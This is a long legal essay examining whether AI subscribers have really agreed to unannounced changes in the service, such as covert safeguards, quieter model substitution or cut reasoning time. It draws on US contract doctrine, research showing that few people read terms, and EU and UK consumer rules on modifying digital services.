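The law has ways of removing particular terms from a document that the user has accepted. Section 211(3) of the Restatement (Second), which deals with surprise, excludes a standard term if the drafter has reason to believe that the other party would not accept the document "if he knew that the writing contained" that term. The official commentary suggests some signs of such a term, such as being bizarre or oppressive, or removing the substance of something the parties expressly agreed on.

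A bare statement that the service may change would probably pass this test. Most people expect software to change, so a provider has no reason to think they would refuse the service over it. A clause allowing the provider to secretly weaken the answers of a model the user picked by name is much more likely to fail, because it undermines what the user chose. The outcry over Claude Fable 5 is some evidence that AI researchers would have refused such a clause. It is weaker evidence about everyone else, since Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect only a tiny share of its customers, and many of the rest might have accepted the clause.

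Section 211(3) also has limited reach, because the Restatement is not a statute and few states have adopted this part of it. Arizona is the best-known exception, but the leading cases there are about insurance.

Courts almost everywhere in the United States can refuse to enforce unconscionable contract terms. In Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture (1965), a store in Washington, D.C. used a clause that kept everything a customer had bought on credit as security until she paid the whole balance. The appeals court held that judges could refuse to enforce such a clause if the customer had no meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favored the store. California courts call these elements procedural and substantive unconscionability. They require both, but more of one can make up for less of the other.

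Standard-form contracts usually involve some procedural unfairness, because the user must take the terms or leave them. Substantive unfairness is harder to prove. Many judges would find a general power to change the service reasonable, but they might be less willing to accept a power to secretly make the service worse while charging the same price. If a court did find the clause unfair, it would usually decline to enforce it, and the user would still have to show that the change breached another promise or another law.

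European consumer law deals more directly with the lack of opportunity to read terms. The European Union's directive on unfair contract terms gives an indicative list of terms that may be unfair, including terms that irrevocably bind consumers who had no real opportunity to become acquainted with them before making the contract.

The ALI's Restatement of Consumer Contracts, which its members approved in 2022, separates whether a consumer has agreed to a term from whether the term is fair. A standard term becomes part of the contract if the consumer agrees to the transaction after receiving reasonable notice of the term and of the company's intention to include it, and a reasonable opportunity to review it. The Restatement calls this "adoption" of the term. Courts then review the term's fairness, mainly through unconscionability and rules against deception. Consumer advocates and a group of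 state attorneys general had opposed an earlier draft because they thought it made adoption too easy.

The choice of word matters for the second premise. On this account, the user agrees to subscribe to ChatGPT, and the clause about changes becomes a term of the contract if the notice was adequate. The claim that the user agreed to the clause itself needs a further argument.

### Whether this deserves to be called agreement

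Karl Llewellyn, the main drafter of the US Uniform Commercial Code, conceded in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960) that people do not assent to the individual clauses of a standard form. He argued that they assent specifically to the few terms they have bargained over and to the general type of deal. They also give what he called blanket assent to any other terms that are not unreasonable or indecent and that do not alter the reasonable meaning of the bargained terms.

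AI subscribers don't bargain, but they consciously choose a few things, such as the plan, the price and often the model. Under Llewellyn's theory, blanket assent would easily cover OpenAI's removal of teaser phrases from GPT-5.3 Instant. It would probably not cover sending a subscriber's questions to a cheaper model under the name of the one they had picked, because they specifically chose the model. The same sentence in the terms could therefore authorize one hidden change and not another, so pointing to that sentence alone may not be enough to show that a subscriber agreed to a change.

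Todd Rakoff thought that even blanket assent favored companies too much. In "Contracts of Adhesion", a 1983 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, he separated the "visible" terms that customers ordinarily shop for, such as price, from the "invisible" remainder. He argued that courts should presume the invisible terms are unenforceable and apply the law's ordinary rules unless the company can justify departing from them. One of his reasons was that automatically enforcing standard forms lets private firms write rules for the public. Courts have not adopted his presumption.

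It would, however, sensibly require a provider defending a clause on unannounced changes in these cases to justify keeping a change quiet as well as making it. Anthropic eventually offered such a justification for Fable 5, arguing that users can probe visible safeguards for weaknesses. OpenAI would struggle to give a comparable reason for taking weeks to mention a cut in thinking time.

In *Boilerplate* (2013), Margaret Jane Radin argues that accepting standard terms is mostly not agreement, because people often do not know that they have received terms or could not understand what they were giving up. In her view, calling this consent stretches the word until it no longer justifies holding people to the terms. She would have courts consider which right a clause takes away, how good the consent was, and how widely the company has used the clause.

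Radin's argument is strongest against the clauses she focuses on, which take away basic legal rights such as access to a court. A clause that lets a company adjust a chatbot is less serious, and most users would not call it the loss of a right. But the same document often contains both kinds of clause. OpenAI's terms for individuals include arbitration provisions alongside the clause on updates, so a subscriber who is unhappy about a hidden change may also have given up the usual way of suing over it.

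Someone can accept nearly everything Radin says about consent and still defend standard terms on economic grounds. Negotiating with each customer would raise a company's costs and therefore its prices. In Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute (1991), the US Supreme Court upheld a clause on passengers' tickets that required lawsuits to be filed in Florida, partly because the savings would tend to lower fares. In ProCD, Easterbrook pointed out that the license's restriction on commercial use let the company charge consumers less than businesses. Without it, businesses could buy the consumer version, and the company might have to raise the consumer price.

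Something similar may be true of AI. A provider that can shift traffic between models, or shorten a model's thinking time, can serve more people with the same computers, and competition may lead it to pass some of the savings on to subscribers. But while customers can compare monthly prices, a hidden reduction in quality is hard to detect and harder to compare with a rival's, so competition does little to prevent it. The defense also supports the power to make changes better than it supports keeping them secret, because adding a line to the release notes takes little effort. And if the defense succeeds, it shows that the clause is useful, not that the user agreed to it.

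### Does a link to a system card bring the card into the contract?

Suppose a user ticks a box accepting a provider's terms, which make the usage policy part of the contract. The policy contains the sentence "We describe our safeguards in each model's system card", with a link. Many pages into the card, the provider discloses that it will covertly weaken some answers. Has the user agreed to have answers covertly weakened?

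A contract can include the terms of another document without reprinting them, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. California courts generally require that the reference be clear and unequivocal, that the drafter bring it to the other side's attention, and that the other side know the document or be able to obtain it easily. The link makes the document easy to obtain.

A user's objection that nobody follows links from terms to policy to card is weaker than it looks. Part of the Ninth Circuit's *Schlueter-Beckner v. SimpliSafe, Inc* (2026), a nonprecedential decision about home alarms, dealt with company terms that incorporated an arbitration association's rules. Users needed several steps to reach the relevant rule, but the court enforced it because the path was clear.

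The better objection is that the sentence only tells readers where to find information, without incorporating anything into the contract. OpenAI, by contrast, writes that its terms "include" a separate document called the Service Terms, which is how a company normally signals that another text is binding. Someone who sees arbitration rules mentioned in a contract can guess that they are there to govern disputes, but few people would guess that a technical report was there to bind them. In a separate opinion in *Berman*, Judge M. Miller Baker, on the Ninth Circuit panel, quoted a California rule that protects people from inconspicuous terms in a document "whose contractual nature is not obvious", and a system card fits that description well.

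The alarm company lost another part of its appeal because two of its web forms labeled the linked terms as if they were only about communications and alerts. The Ninth Circuit held that a reasonable consumer would have believed the label, so no agreement was formed on those screens. An AI company would have much the same problem if it labeled a link as technical information about safeguards and later treated it as permission to weaken answers.

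A provider could write a stronger sentence, such as "The system card forms part of this policy." That might well incorporate the card into the terms. But system cards describe what a company has done or plans to do, so a court would have to decide whether a description of a practice also counts as the user's permission for it. The court would also have to decide which version applies. Anthropic revised the Fable 5 card two days after publishing it, so customers who signed up on June 9 and June 12 would have accepted different statements on this point. Customers could also challenge a surprising term deep in such a long document under section 211(3) in a state that follows it, or as unconscionable elsewhere.

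Incorporation would also bind the provider. If the revised Fable 5 card were part of the contract, a user of Anthropic's apps could argue that the company had promised to identify the model that answered whenever a request fell back to an Opus model, and could sue if it didn't. Other statements in the card could also become promises, including some that the safety researchers who wrote them never meant as commitments to customers.

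## How few people read terms and what follows

In law, a click can count as agreement to terms the user has never opened. People who defend a hidden change by pointing to the terms usually also mean that the user knew the service might change in that way, or could easily have found out. Researchers have gathered a good deal of evidence on this factual claim, mostly from software shops, social networks and ordinary websites rather than AI services.

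### What people do when they meet the terms

Browsing records are the best evidence on whether people open terms, since they don't depend on people's reports of their own habits. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the license agreement.

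Bakos and colleagues' 2009 working paper, which covers a slightly smaller sample, has more detail. Shoppers opened the license in 55 of 120,545 visits to software retailers. They spent a median of 29 seconds on it, although the average license was 2,277 words long and would have taken eight to ten minutes to read. Shoppers were somewhat more likely to open the licenses of small companies and of free programs. They may have been relying on the reputations of the larger companies, which would be reasonable.

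The researchers left out companies that made customers click "I agree" during checkout, to see who would look at a license voluntarily. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) tested how people treat terms shown during sign-up. They asked 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. According to IBTimes UK, they presented the task as a pre-launch evaluation of the site. About three quarters of the participants used a quick-join option that skipped the privacy policy. All participants saw the 4,316-word terms of service and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. At 250 words a minute, they could have read about 5% of the text in that time.

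The terms included a clause about sharing data with the National Security Agency and with employers, and another that required users to give up their first-born child as payment. In the study, 98% of participants missed these clauses, and 93% accepted the terms. The stakes were low, and someone who noticed the clause about children may have taken it for a joke, but that doesn't explain why participants spent an average of only 51 seconds on the terms.

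People describe their reading habits more favorably in surveys. Pew Research Center's *Key findings about Americans and data privacy* (2023) reports that nearly six in ten Americans frequently skip reading privacy policies. MediaPost's *Many Americans Still Don't Know What Companies Do With Their Data* gives the exact figure as 56% and adds that 69% see the policies as just something to get past. PetaPixel's *40% of Americans Never Read The Data Privacy Policies They Sign* (2026) covers a newer but weaker source, a commercial survey of 1,000 American adults.

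If these answers were accurate, a large minority of people would be reading policies at least some of the time, which is hard to reconcile with one or two shoppers in 1,000. People may care more about privacy policies than about software licenses. Some may count a quick glance as reading, or be embarrassed to admit how little they read. Bakos and colleagues suspected a large upward bias of this kind in earlier surveys of students.

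People who do read the terms may also not understand or remember them. Researchers at MIT gave people legal texts and tested what they could remember. Progressive Charlestown's *Legalese Fatigue* (2023), a reprinted article about the research, reports that people without legal training scored about 38%. Lawyers did much better. So even a subscriber who read a provider's terms from beginning to end might not remember the sentence about changes to the service.

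### How long reading would take

Most people have a good reason for not reading. In 2008, McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated how much time Americans would need to read the privacy policy of every website they visited, once a year. They collected the policies of 75 popular sites and found a median length of 2,514 words, or about ten minutes at 250 words a minute. They then estimated that a typical user visited 1,462 different sites a year. Multiplying the two gives about 244 hours, or 40 minutes a day. (The article's conclusion gives 201 hours, but its own calculation supports the higher number.)

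Skimming a policy still takes time. In a separate test with 212 people, McDonald and Cranor asked participants to find a company's street address, which was always near the end of the policy, and this took about six minutes. Answering five simple questions about a policy took most people around 20 minutes.

Someone choosing an AI subscription, though, needs to read only one company's terms and usage policy. That might take half an hour rather than 244 hours, and it does not seem too much to ask before spending hundreds of dollars a year. The objection that reading takes too long is therefore fairly weak for the documents that make up the contract.

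The objection that few people read disclosures is much stronger against system cards, which tend to contain the more specific statements. The 319-page card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has about 580,000 characters, or roughly 95,000 words. At 250 words a minute, it would take over six hours to read, about as long as 38 privacy policies of the median length in McDonald and Cranor's sample. Most customers would need longer because it is also technical.

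The two paragraphs about hidden safeguards that Willison reproduced from the card total about 140 words, which a reader could finish in 35 seconds. Nearly all the effort was in finding them. A text search would have been quick, but only for someone who already suspected such a passage existed and could guess its wording.

### Whether the language is the problem

Some scholars blame the writing. Benoliel and Becher (2019), in *The Duty to Read the Unreadable*, scored the sign-up contracts of 500 popular American websites with two standard formulas. One of them, the Flesch-Kincaid test, estimates the years of schooling a reader needs:

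grade = 0.39 × (average words per sentence) + 11.8 × (average syllables per word) − 15.59

Guidelines for consumer documents recommend an eighth-grade reading level or lower. *The Duty to Read the Unreadable* reports a median grade level of 14.9, or nearly three years of college, and 498 of the 500 contracts were above the recommended level. On a second formula, Flesch Reading Ease, the contracts scored about the same as academic journal articles. Benoliel and Becher argue that it is unfair to hold people responsible for reading what they cannot reasonably read.

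These formulas measure only the text. Nobody in the study read the contracts or answered questions about them. Reversing the order of the words in every sentence would produce gibberish with the same score.

Arbel (2024), in *The Readability of Contracts*, is much more skeptical. In a collection of 2 million contracts, Arbel found that consumer agreements had median readability scores almost indistinguishable from those of daily news articles. Different readability tools also gave grades up to 4.6 years apart for the same text. The usual guideline rests partly on the common belief that Americans cannot read above an eighth-grade level, which Arbel disputes. The law professor David Hoffman sensibly concludes in *Consumer Contracts are Fairly Readable, Suprisingly Sloppy, and Sometimes Irrelevant* that consumer contracts are not especially hard to read, but that they are long and people don't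 read them.

The dispute about readability has limited bearing on hidden changes. Anthropic's sentence "Our Services are novel and will change" has seven words and ten syllables, which the readability formula scores at about a fourth-grade level, so almost any adult user could understand it. Simpler language would help people find and understand a specific statement, but it cannot make a statement this general more informative.

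The same limit applies to having an AI read the terms. In *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers*, Arbel and Becher consider what would happen to consumer law if language models could read, explain and evaluate contracts for people. Arbel later tested the idea in *How Smart Are Smart Readers?* According to a summary of that paper, the models made contracts much shorter and simpler but sometimes misinterpreted or omitted terms. Today's models are considerably better, so they probably make such errors less often.

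An AI model could spare customers most of the work of reading a document like the Fable 5 card. A customer could upload all 319 pages and ask whether Anthropic planned to change any answers without telling the user, and a good model would very likely find the passage. But the customer would have to know that the card existed and think to ask, and many would do neither. If the customer uploaded only the American consumer terms, the model could do little more than repeat that Anthropic may modify the services without notice.

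So the factual claim is false for most users. They have not read the sentence that permits changes, and would have learned little about any particular change if they had. This does not alter the legal account of assent, since courts already assume that people don't read the terms. But someone who relies on the second premise cannot also assume that the user knew.

Users who skip the terms may reasonably expect to be bound by the usual sort of thing, but it is less clear that they have accepted the risk of whatever the provider later decides not to mention. One could object that people who choose not to read accept the risk, just as a traveler who skips the weather forecast can't blame anyone else for getting wet. This has some force for the sentences in a short contract. Unlike the rain, though, a hidden change is made by the provider, who also controls how easy it is to discover.

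### What fine print does after the fact

Unread terms can affect users even before a lawyer gets involved. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) reports four studies of how laypeople respond when a seller lies about a deal and the customer signs without reading the fine print that contradicts the lie. The law often lets victims of fraud out of the contract, but laypeople tended to think that the written terms were binding anyway. Fine print also made them less inclined to complain or take legal action.

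Suppose a subscriber discovers that a smaller model has been answering under the name of the one they chose. They look up the terms for the first time and find that they allow the provider to modify the service without notice. Many people would stop there and blame themselves for not reading the terms earlier. They might well have a good claim that the provider deceived them, but they would never pursue it.

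The psychologist and law professor Tess Wilkinson-Ryan has studied a related inconsistency in how people judge consent. Most people regard consent to standard terms as less meaningful than consent to negotiated terms, but this has little effect on whom they blame when something goes wrong. They hold the consumer responsible in both cases.

The common intuition that a user who complains about a hidden change "agreed to it" is poor evidence that the provider's disclosure made the change legitimate. Many people seem to have this intuition even when they also believe that the agreement barely counted as one.

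Wilkinson-Ryan also questions the common view that extra disclosure can't hurt. A disclosure that nobody uses when deciding whether to buy can still shift blame from the company to the customer afterwards. If so, a general reservation in the terms might leave users worse off than silence, because it gives them no useful warning and discourages them from complaining.

### The argument that disclosure does not work

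Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider generalize from findings like these in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). The book is about mandated disclosure, the practice of requiring companies, doctors and others to give people information to help them make better decisions. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that it rarely works and that lawmakers should mostly stop relying on it.

Part of their argument is that a disclosure can become useless if any one of several steps fails. Lawmakers must identify the information people need, companies must present it properly, and people must notice it, read it, understand it and use it well. They also describe two problems of quantity. Overload happens when a single disclosure contains more than anyone can absorb, and accumulation happens when even short disclosures compete with all the others a person receives. The Fable 5 card is a good example of overload,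 and McDonald and Cranor's 1,462 websites are a good example of accumulation.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider don't think simpler notices would solve this, because a shorter description doesn't make a complicated choice simpler, and a short notice still has to compete for attention. The browsing records are consistent with their pessimism. Bakos and colleagues concluded that shoppers ignored licenses however accessible they were, and that disclosure alone was unlikely to get a meaningful number of people to read them.

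If this thesis is right, it weakens the argument that disclosure is enough, because that argument requires some connection between the published statement and what the user accepted. But the thesis is strongest against disclosures that require study, such as a mortgage form or a long privacy policy. A line under an answer naming the model that wrote it is easier to use, because the user is already looking at the answer, needs only one fact, and can act on it immediately by double-checking the answer or trying again. Some users would ignore even this, but nothing in the evidence about unread contracts suggests that they would do so at anything like the same rate.

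Disclosure can also be useful when customers don't read it. As McDonald and Cranor point out, American companies originally did not have to publish privacy policies, but once they published them, the Federal Trade Commission could act against those that broke their promises. Regulators and journalists could similarly use a published description of AI behavior to hold the provider to account. That is a good reason to want one, but the description is not evidence that users agreed to anything.

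### The argument that a few readers are enough

Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued in a 1979 law review article that a market can protect people who never read contracts, as long as enough other customers do. The minority who read refuse to buy on bad terms. If the seller cannot tell readers from non-readers, it has to offer everyone the terms that the readers want. In the ProCD case, Judge Easterbrook relied on similar reasoning about competition between sellers.

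Whether enough subscribers read the terms to make a provider improve them depends on the cost of the improvement and the profit from each subscriber. Suppose a provider has 1,000 subscribers and makes a $10 monthly profit on each. Promising never to substitute a cheaper model would cost it $1 per subscriber, or $1,000 a month in total. If 200 subscribers read the terms and would leave without the promise, the provider would lose $2,000 a month by refusing, so it makes the promise. If only two would leave, it would lose $20, so it doesn't. The break-even point is 100 subscribers, or 10%. In general, the share of customers who read the terms and would leave has to exceed the cost of the better term per customer divided by the profit per customer.

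Bakos and colleagues tried to estimate this share for software. They used the price of technical support, about 20% of the product's price, as a rough guide to the cost of good terms. Since an extra copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, the necessary share of readers would also be about 20%. They observed a share of around 0.1%, which is 200 times too small. They also checked whether shoppers were learning about licenses from consumer and technology websites. In 148,552 browsing sessions, only three shoppers had viewed a page with information about license terms on those sites.

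This is strong evidence against the theory for terms that were expensive to offer in the software market of 2007. It is weaker evidence for terms that cost sellers little. By the same arithmetic, a minority of 0.1% could still win a term that cost the seller less than a thousandth of the price. Release notes cost very little to write, but a promise to announce every deliberate change may cost the provider much more in lost savings. If announcing a switch to a cheaper model would cause complaints and cancellations, the ability to switch quietly could be worth a lot of money, and a few readers would not be enough to win the promise.

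Some evidence also suggests that sellers behave better than they would if nobody were watching. Bakos and colleagues cite an analysis of 647 software licenses, almost all of which were harsher than the law's default rules, though not all gave buyers only the legal minimum. Something must have restrained those companies, but not necessarily customers reading the terms. Companies may worry about their reputations, or write strict terms and then treat customers more generously when they complain, as Anthropic did when it reset usage limits after the problems with Claude Code.

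Schwartz later became less confident about relying on readers. In *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, Ayres and Schwartz (2014) describe a software license in which PC Pitstop offered a reward to anyone who read the relevant section and got in touch. Four months passed before someone claimed the $1,000 prize. Ayres and Schwartz call the ideal of a duty to read unworkable. They would let sellers enforce unexpected and unfavorable terms only if those terms appeared in a standard warning box.

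### Claude Fable 5 as a test

The Fable 5 case looks like a success for the informed minority. Very few customers are likely to have read the whole system card, but a few experts found the passage, and their objections were enough to make Anthropic reverse the policy. Customers who had never heard of system cards also benefited.

The pressure came from public criticism rather than the lost sales Schwartz and Wilde describe, or at least lost sales had no time to matter much. Researchers shared their findings, journalists reported them, and Anthropic had to consider its reputation among the researchers it hires from and works with. This is closer to the reputational mechanism that Bakos and colleagues set aside because they could not test it with their data. It is more hopeful in one respect, since a single reader with an audience can have as much effect as thousands who say nothing.

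People took months to notice PC Pitstop's clause but less than a day to notice Anthropic's. Part of the reason is that researchers and journalists are eager to read a new system card to learn what the model can do, and nobody opens a software license for that reason. Experts are therefore likely to read a disclosure in a system card, while few people of any kind read a clause in the contract itself. Website contracts are also often poorly organized, which makes more work for consumer advocates and watchdogs as well as ordinary readers. *Messy Contracts* (Benoliel and Becher, 2024) examined the sign-up agreements of 100 leading websites and found that they routinely lacked tables of contents and informative headings.

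It also helped that the people who read the card were the people the policy would affect. AI researchers understood what "steering vectors" meant, had a personal reason to object, and already had large audiences. If the hidden change had instead been a safeguard that weakened answers about immigration appeals, or a cheaper model for users writing in Tagalog, the people affected would have been much less likely to read a system card, and those who did read it might not have noticed or cared. The few people who read disclosures therefore protect other users only when they want the same things.

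Schwartz and Wilde's condition that sellers cannot tell customers apart is a particular problem for AI. A software company in 2007 offered everyone the same license, but an AI provider can change the service for one country, price plan or type of request. Anthropic expected the original Fable 5 safeguards to affect very few organizations. A provider could in principle give full quality to well-known reviewers and large customers and a worse service to everyone else. There is no evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI has done this, but both could, and the theory depends on sellers being unable to.

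If Anthropic had published only a general clause such as "we may modify our services," an expert who read it on June 9 would have had nothing to report, because it doesn't identify any practice that a person could object to. Customers also cannot easily avoid such clauses by switching providers, since other providers have similar ones. Anthropic's consumer terms include a clause on modification without notice, which does not seem to have caused anything comparable to the reaction in June.

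If a provider makes a change and publishes nothing about it, reading the terms doesn't help even experts, who would have to discover the change from the model's behavior. In the Claude Code case, thousands of logged sessions were not enough to establish what had changed, and a covertly weakened answer would be even harder to recognize. The experts who objected to the Fable 5 safeguards, by contrast, were responding to a written plan.

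This gives companies an awkward incentive to disclose less. Anthropic was criticized because it described its plan fairly precisely, and it would probably have avoided the criticism, at least for a while, by leaving those two paragraphs out. Another provider's lawyers might advise keeping the terms vague and not mentioning the practice in the system card. If an employee or a researcher later exposed it, the provider would face the original complaint along with an accusation of concealment. But a company will worry less about this if it thinks discovery is unlikely, as it may reasonably think for changes of this kind.

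## Whether the provider may reserve a right to change the service

A provider that keeps its terms vague gives experts little to criticize, but it may also lose legal protection as a result. The third premise is that someone who agrees that a service may change has agreed to each later change, including unannounced ones. American courts accept something close to this but disagree on the limits. In the European Union the premise is false for most consumers, because a provider that uses its right to change a digital service must also tell them about the change.

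### New terms and a changed service

A gym changes its contract when it adds a cancellation fee, and it changes its service when it closes the sauna. If it does either without its members' agreement, lawyers call it unilateral modification, but the rules for the two can be quite different.

Hidden changes to AI usually alter the service rather than the contract. When OpenAI cut GPT-5.2's thinking time, it did not change its terms of use, so its promise to give notice of new terms did not apply. Similarly, American judges have decided many cases about companies that rewrote their contracts, often to add arbitration clauses, but far fewer about companies that quietly supplied something worse under the old contract.

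If the original terms include a broad clause that lets the provider change anything about the service, the provider never needs to rewrite them to cover a change, so users never receive a notice of new terms.

The distinction is less clear when the contract promises a particular feature. If a provider sells a plan "with high reasoning effort by default", lowering that default departs from the contract, so the provider needs a clause that allows it. A contract that names only the model and the price gives the provider much more freedom to change the service.

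### American limits on a power to change anything

A painter who promises to paint a house "unless I change my mind" has promised nothing. American lawyers call this an illusory promise. Each side of a contract must give or promise something, so if the painter offers nothing else, the homeowner can't be held to the deal.

In Harris v. Blockbuster (2009), a federal court in Texas applied this idea to online terms. Cathryn Harris had sued the video-rental chain for sharing customers' rental choices on Facebook, and Blockbuster tried to send the case to arbitration under its terms. But it had reserved the right to change those terms "at any time, and at its sole discretion", with or without notice. Although Blockbuster had never withdrawn its promise to arbitrate, the judge found the promise illusory because the company could have done so whenever it liked, even for disputes that had already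 begun.

The same argument would not help most AI subscribers, even though terms that allow modification without notice look vulnerable to it. Harris wanted to escape a term, and could do so by showing that Blockbuster had promised nothing in return. A subscriber who complains about weaker answers wants to enforce a promise, so proving that the provider never made one would help them little.

Many courts prefer to limit the company's power instead of declaring its promise illusory. Under section 205 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, every contract imposes a duty of good faith and fair dealing. A company with discretion under a contract must use it honestly and in line with what both sides could reasonably have expected. Because this duty limits what the company can do, its promise is not illusory.

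In the best-known example, Badie v. Bank of America (1998), the bank's agreements let it change "any term, condition, service or feature" of an account. In 1992 it put leaflets in customers' monthly bills announcing that disputes would now go to arbitration or a similar procedure. A California appeals court held that the clause did not authorize this, because it let the bank change terms only on matters that the parties had in mind at the start. The original agreements had not dealt with how to resolve disputes, so customers could not have foreseen that the bank would use the clause to add terms on that subject.

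A court applying this reasoning to an AI service would probably draw the line roughly where section 211(3) does. It would allow ordinary adjustments to speed and style, but a provider would find it harder to defend safeguards like the original ones in Claude Fable 5.

Other California decisions are less helpful to customers. In Third Story Music v. Waits (1995), a production company had sold Warner the right to market Tom Waits's early recordings, under a contract that also let Warner choose not to market them. Warner turned down a licensing offer because Waits objected. The appeals court refused to use good faith to override that express right. Warner had already given something for the rights, including a guaranteed payment, so the contract was not illusory and the court did not need to imply a duty of good faith to make it binding.

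A provider would argue that its subscribers are in the production company's position, since they have received access to a working chatbot and the contract plainly allows modification. The words "without notice" would help the provider even more. A judge who wants to protect subscribers can fairly easily hold that a general power to modify does not cover bizarre or dishonest changes, but it is harder to hold that good faith requires notice when the contract allows changes without it. Good faith is therefore more likely to limit what a provider may change than to require it to disclose changes.

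### Notice of new terms

When a company does rewrite its contract, American courts are more demanding. Joe Douglas bought long-distance telephone service from a company that Talk America later took over. Talk America posted a new contract on its website with extra charges, an arbitration clause and a ban on class actions, but according to Douglas it never told him. He kept using the service for four years. In Douglas v. U.S. District Court (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that his continued use was not acceptance, because customers have "no obligation to check the terms on a periodic basis". The judges pointed out that Douglas would have had to visit the site every day and compare every word with his old contract to detect a change.

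That practical point is even stronger for a hidden change in AI behavior, because Douglas could at least have found and read the new contract, while a ChatGPT subscriber has nothing to compare. But the Ninth Circuit's legal conclusion does not extend as easily to such a change. Talk America was proposing a new contract, which needed Douglas's acceptance, whereas a provider that lowers a model's reasoning effort is relying on a clause the subscriber already accepted.

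The American Law Institute's Restatement of Consumer Contracts lets a business change its standard terms during a continuing relationship if it gives consumers reasonable notice, a reasonable opportunity to review the new term, and a way to reject it and stay on the old ones. The contract may instead let consumers leave without unreasonable cost. The business must also propose the change in good faith and may not use it to undermine a promise that was part of the original bargain. This would be a sensible model for changes to an AI service, but the rule covers only changes to terms, so it would not require notice from a provider that changes the AI's behavior without changing its terms.

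Courts and legislatures disagree about when one side may change a contract on its own. California courts often uphold a contract that one side can change at will by requiring that side to act in good faith. In Carey v. 24 Hour Fitness (2012), the federal appeals court that covers Texas refused to enforce a gym chain's arbitration agreement with its employees because the chain could have applied changes to existing disputes. A Delaware statute takes the opposite position from Badie v. Bank of America (1998) and lets banks amend a credit card agreement after giving notice, even on a subject that nobody originally had in mind. Judges also differ on whether a mass email followed by continued use counts as acceptance, especially when the customer denies having seen the email.

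Business customers large enough to negotiate can avoid some of these difficulties. A hospital that uses a model to summarize patient records might insist on a fixed snapshot for twelve months, 90 days' warning before the provider withdraws it, and a refund if the hospital cancels over a change. Since a snapshot fixes only the weights, the contract should also cover the system prompt, the effort setting, routing and steering. OpenAI's standard terms promise an email to businesses when an update "materially reduces" functionality, but the parties could dispute whether that covers a cut in reasoning time, since the model would still have all the same functions. A two-person design studio would probably have to accept that standard wording.

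### Article 19 of the EU's digital content directive

Article 19 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) governs changes to digital content and services that a company supplies to consumers over a period of time, such as a chatbot subscription. The directive can also cover users who provide personal data instead of paying money, so free accounts are not automatically excluded.

Article 19's conditions do not apply to changes that are necessary to keep the service "in conformity", meaning in line with the contract and with the quality and features that consumers can reasonably expect from a service of that type. A security patch is the obvious example. An AI provider might argue that an urgent safeguard also qualifies, but it could hardly argue this for a cut in thinking time to shorten waits.

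For any other modification, the company must meet these conditions:

1. The contract allows the modification and gives a valid reason for it.
2. The consumer pays nothing extra.
3. The company informs the consumer of the modification clearly and comprehensibly.
4. If the modification does more than minor harm to the consumer's access or use, the company also gives reasonable advance notice and a right to leave.

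The contract must give a valid reason for the change, so a bare statement that the service may change would fail. The requirement is not very strict, however. The directive's recitals (its introductory notes) list examples of valid reasons, such as a new technical environment, an increased number of users and other important operational needs. A provider could therefore write that it may reduce reasoning effort when demand is high. A clause that mentioned only safety and security would not obviously cover that reduction.

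The provider can't charge subscribers for the modification. It is less clear whether a provider breaks this rule if it lowers the quality of a €20 plan and sells the old quality for €30. Subscribers still pay €20 for the modified service, but they have to pay €30 to keep what they had.

The requirement to give users clear information matters most for hidden changes. It applies to every modification under Article 19, however small. A consumer contract can't remove it, even if the user agreed in advance to do without notice, because the directive's protections are mandatory. The article does not prescribe how to provide the information, but it is doubtful that an entry in the provider's release notes is enough when most subscribers have no reason to visit that page. OpenAI's entry about its January cut also came weeks late.

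If a modification has a negative effect that is more than minor, the provider must explain beforehand what will change and when, in an email or another form that the consumer can keep. It must also mention the right to cancel free of charge. That right lasts for 30 days from the modification or from the day the consumer receives the information, whichever is later, so it cannot expire while the provider stays silent. The consumer has no such right if the provider lets them keep the unmodified service at no extra cost. An AI company might comply most easily by leaving the old model or setting in the menu.

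Anthropic's European terms follow much of Article 19, but in them the company promises notice only "where feasible", an exception that Article 19 doesn't contain. Anthropic can't rely on its own wording to avoid the statutory duty.

Lawyers still have to settle some basic points, including what counts as a modification. *Modifications on the digital content or digital service by the trader* (2021), a law journal article on these rules, discusses that question. A new snapshot surely counts. A lower default setting should count too, since it changes the answers that most subscribers get, but one could argue that a user who can reset it still has the same service. Member states cannot settle the matter by weakening the rules, because the European Union has fully harmonized the law on modification.

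The directive also lets a company supply something below the normally expected standard if it specifically told the consumer, when they made the contract, that a particular characteristic would fall short. The consumer must also have accepted that shortfall "expressly and separately". Accepting the whole terms of service with one click would not be enough.

### Unfair terms in the EU and the UK

The clause may also be invalid. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. The directive's indicative list of potentially unfair terms includes those that let a company alter the contract without a valid reason specified in it, and those that let it alter any characteristic of the product or service without a valid reason. A clause that reserves the right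 to change anything for any reason fits both descriptions.

In RWE Vertrieb (2013), a gas supplier defended a clause that let it change prices by arguing that it told customers about each increase and let them leave. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that this could not, in principle, make up for failing to explain the reasons and method for price changes before customers signed. By the same reasoning, a provider should explain in the contract why it might change the service, so that consumers can decide whether to subscribe, and also announce the changes, so that they can decide whether to stay.

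The United Kingdom left the EU before Article 19 took effect and has no direct equivalent. Its Consumer Rights Act 2015 keeps the older approach of listing suspect terms, including those that let a company alter the characteristics of digital content or services without a valid reason. Under section 40, a company that has reserved the right to modify digital content must still ensure that the modified version is of satisfactory quality, fit for its purpose and as described. The company may add or improve features as long as the content still matches its description.

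A British subscriber therefore has a good case if a provider advertises one model and supplies another, because the service no longer matches the description. If the provider keeps the same model but cuts its reasoning time, the subscriber has to argue that the answers are no longer satisfactory, which is difficult because the quality of AI answers varies so much anyway. The act imposes no general duty to announce each change. Section 40 covers only digital content, and it is unclear whether courts would treat a chatbot subscription as digital content or as a service.

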